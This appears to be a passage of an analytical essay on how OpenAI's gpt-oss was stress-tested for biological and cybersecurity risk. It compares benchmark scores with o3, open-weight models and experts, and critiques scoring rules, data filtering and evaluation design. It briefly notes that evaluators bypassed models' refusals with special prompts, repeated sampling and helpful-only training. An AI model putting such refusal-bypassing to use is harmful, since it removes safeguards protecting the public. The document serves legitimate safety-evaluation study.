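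METR was less satisfied with how OpenAI planned to interpret the scores. ProtocolQA was especially important because o3 had beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI had to correct it and rerun all the models. OpenAI told METR that it had set its thresholds for high biological and chemical capability in advance. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders can't check which results would have changed its decision.

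### The comparison with o3, other open models and experts

Wallace and colleagues also tested a helpful-only o3 with a browser and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. All these models are now more than a year old.

| Model | Long-form threat questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, with browser and biology training | 71.5% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
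| o3, helpful-only, with browser | 72.0% | 76.9% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4% | 68.7% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6% | 74.6% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8% | 67.8% | 22.1% | 16.7% |

The test conditions were unequal. The three open models had no browser and no further training, and OpenAI got past their refusals with special prompts and repeated sampling. Wallace and colleagues argue that most of these differences favour gpt-oss, so a model that still beats it is probably more capable. They treat the score differences on the long-form questions as noise. The top scorer on tacit knowledge is unclear, because their text has the trained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while OpenAI names o3 as the highest scorer.

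Every model that answered the long-form questions scored between 62% and 77%. The test distinguishes models that refuse from those that comply, but hardly measures differences among the compliant ones. The trained gpt-oss and o3 differ by half a point on these questions and by 11 points on ProtocolQA.

Human experts are another known-high group, since their qualifications are evidence of knowledge from outside the test. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench they beat every model, as expected. On the long-form questions they scored about 20%, far below all the models that complied. The models may have known more of what the questions asked, or the marking scheme may reward long, complete answers, which models produce more readily than busy scientists do. Until it is clear which explanation is right, a score above the expert baseline on that test is weak evidence of expert ability.

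SecureBio ran four more tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the trained versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included practical tasks and manual testing, the trained gpt-oss ranked below o3 in reliability and depth, a difference the question sets alone would not have shown.

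In a later evaluation, SecureBio found that two newer models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of the same tests, which cover pathogens and molecular biology. Both models did well on the questions they answered, so, as with Fable 5, neither their raw scores nor their corrected scores can be fairly compared with the earlier results.

### A model trained on less biology

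The study also compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs similarly on general benchmarks. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's original training by about half, but hadn't done this for o4-mini. If the cut reduced what gpt-oss knew, gpt-oss should have scored lower than o4-mini in biology.

Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same helpful-only training as gpt-oss, so refusals could not explain a difference in scores. They found that gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. Either half the data was enough to learn the material, or the scores don't depend on the knowledge that was lost. The result is evidence against the tests only if separate evidence shows that gpt-oss knew less.

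Casper and colleagues contrast this result with other studies in which filtering the original training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk. They suggest that the details of the filtering matter, but developers often don't report how much data they removed. Benchmarks can therefore detect missing knowledge in some cases. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents could raise its scores further.

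### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player finds a weakness in a practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges at high-school, collegiate and uncategorised levels. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. It also removed the Cybench challenges that overlapped with its other sets.

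Training slightly raised the score on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. The trained model scored 3 points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an operation from start to finish, every model scored zero without help.

Neither of the two main sources of improvement in biology helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task, so removing refusals could not improve its results. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating. However, the professional challenges are public, so the model's original training may have included some of them.

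This makes the cybersecurity experiment a cleaner test of domain training than the biology one, even without a matched control. Its near-zero result has at least two possible explanations.

### Little learned, or no way to use it

The training may have taught the model very little. It used only 264 challenges, which covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also tried supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, which didn't help either, so the model was probably not just resisting reinforcement learning.

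OpenAI left the trained version out of its results for high-school and collegiate challenges because it had been trained on them. This kept the comparison fair but removed the simplest check on whether the training had worked. New challenges of the same kind and difficulty would have been a better check. If the model had improved on those but not on the professional set, that would have shown it had learned something the harder test didn't detect.

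The other explanation is that the model learned but couldn't use what it knew. Wallace and colleagues favour a version of this because most of the failures they saw were general. They add that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in the general skills involved, so a little more practice in one field was unlikely to fix those failures.

Hints should help to show whether the models partly lacked knowledge of what to do or had difficulty carrying out a plan, because hints supply the plan. However, OpenAI's two documents give conflicting accounts of whether hints helped on the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues report that all models scored zero unless they had hints, whereas OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

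Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A few more attempts would fix most failures if they were random slips, so this slow progress suggests that the model keeps failing the same challenges for the same reasons. These could be missing knowledge or a persistent tendency such as giving up early.

The scoring rule may also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. For independent attempts with a success rate of p, the chance of this is:

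1 − (1 − p)¹²

A model that solves a challenge a third of the time already has a 99% chance of credit for it, so doubling its success rate would barely change the score. Raising the rate from 2% to 5% would increase the chance of credit from about 22% to 46%. The score therefore rises with progress on challenges that the model can almost never solve, but hardly reflects greater reliability on the others. Also publishing the average success rate per attempt would show both.

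None of this evidence settles the question for the professional challenges. The simulated networks can't settle it either, because every version scored zero on them. The flat scores are a reason to doubt that this training made gpt-oss more dangerous, but they aren't evidence that the challenges fail to measure cybersecurity knowledge.

### Specialised models for security and biological sequences

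*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines what cybersecurity training changed inside a language model. It compares Foundation-Sec, the tuned model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with the same architecture. Both models had to classify scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating tasks on Windows computers, as malicious or harmless.

The two models reached decisions through broadly the same internal process. Security training had concentrated the computation in fewer components near the end of that process and strengthened the link between certain PowerShell terms and a decision to block the script, rather than building a new detector. The models differed in accuracy because they handled harmless scripts differently, not because one caught more malicious scripts.

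This is direct evidence that domain training can change a score mostly by adjusting an ability the model already had. The model also learned new links to particular terms, so the result isn't only recovered knowledge. Refusals are unlikely to matter in a task with two permitted answers, and the classification doesn't depend on a browser. But the general Llama model isn't a matched control, so the comparison can't separate the effect of security content from that of more training. The comparison also covers only one narrow defensive task.

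Biological sequence models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They don't hold conversations, so refusals don't complicate testing them. Instead of teaching them to refuse, developers can withhold hazardous data from their training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) argues for testing such models on the assumption that an attacker has the weights and can train the model further on public data or examine its internal representations.

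A known-groups comparison could use the model trained without the withheld data as the low group and a version further trained on that data as the high group. Differences in compliance or browser access would not explain any gain. The evaluator would still need a matched control trained on unrelated sequence data.

Overlap between training and test data would be harder to rule out for biological sequences than for written questions. Related organisms have similar sequences, so a test sequence can be a near-copy of a training sequence even if their names differ. Splitting the data by how closely the sequences are related, rather than at random, would make it more likely that a gain reflects something general the model learned.
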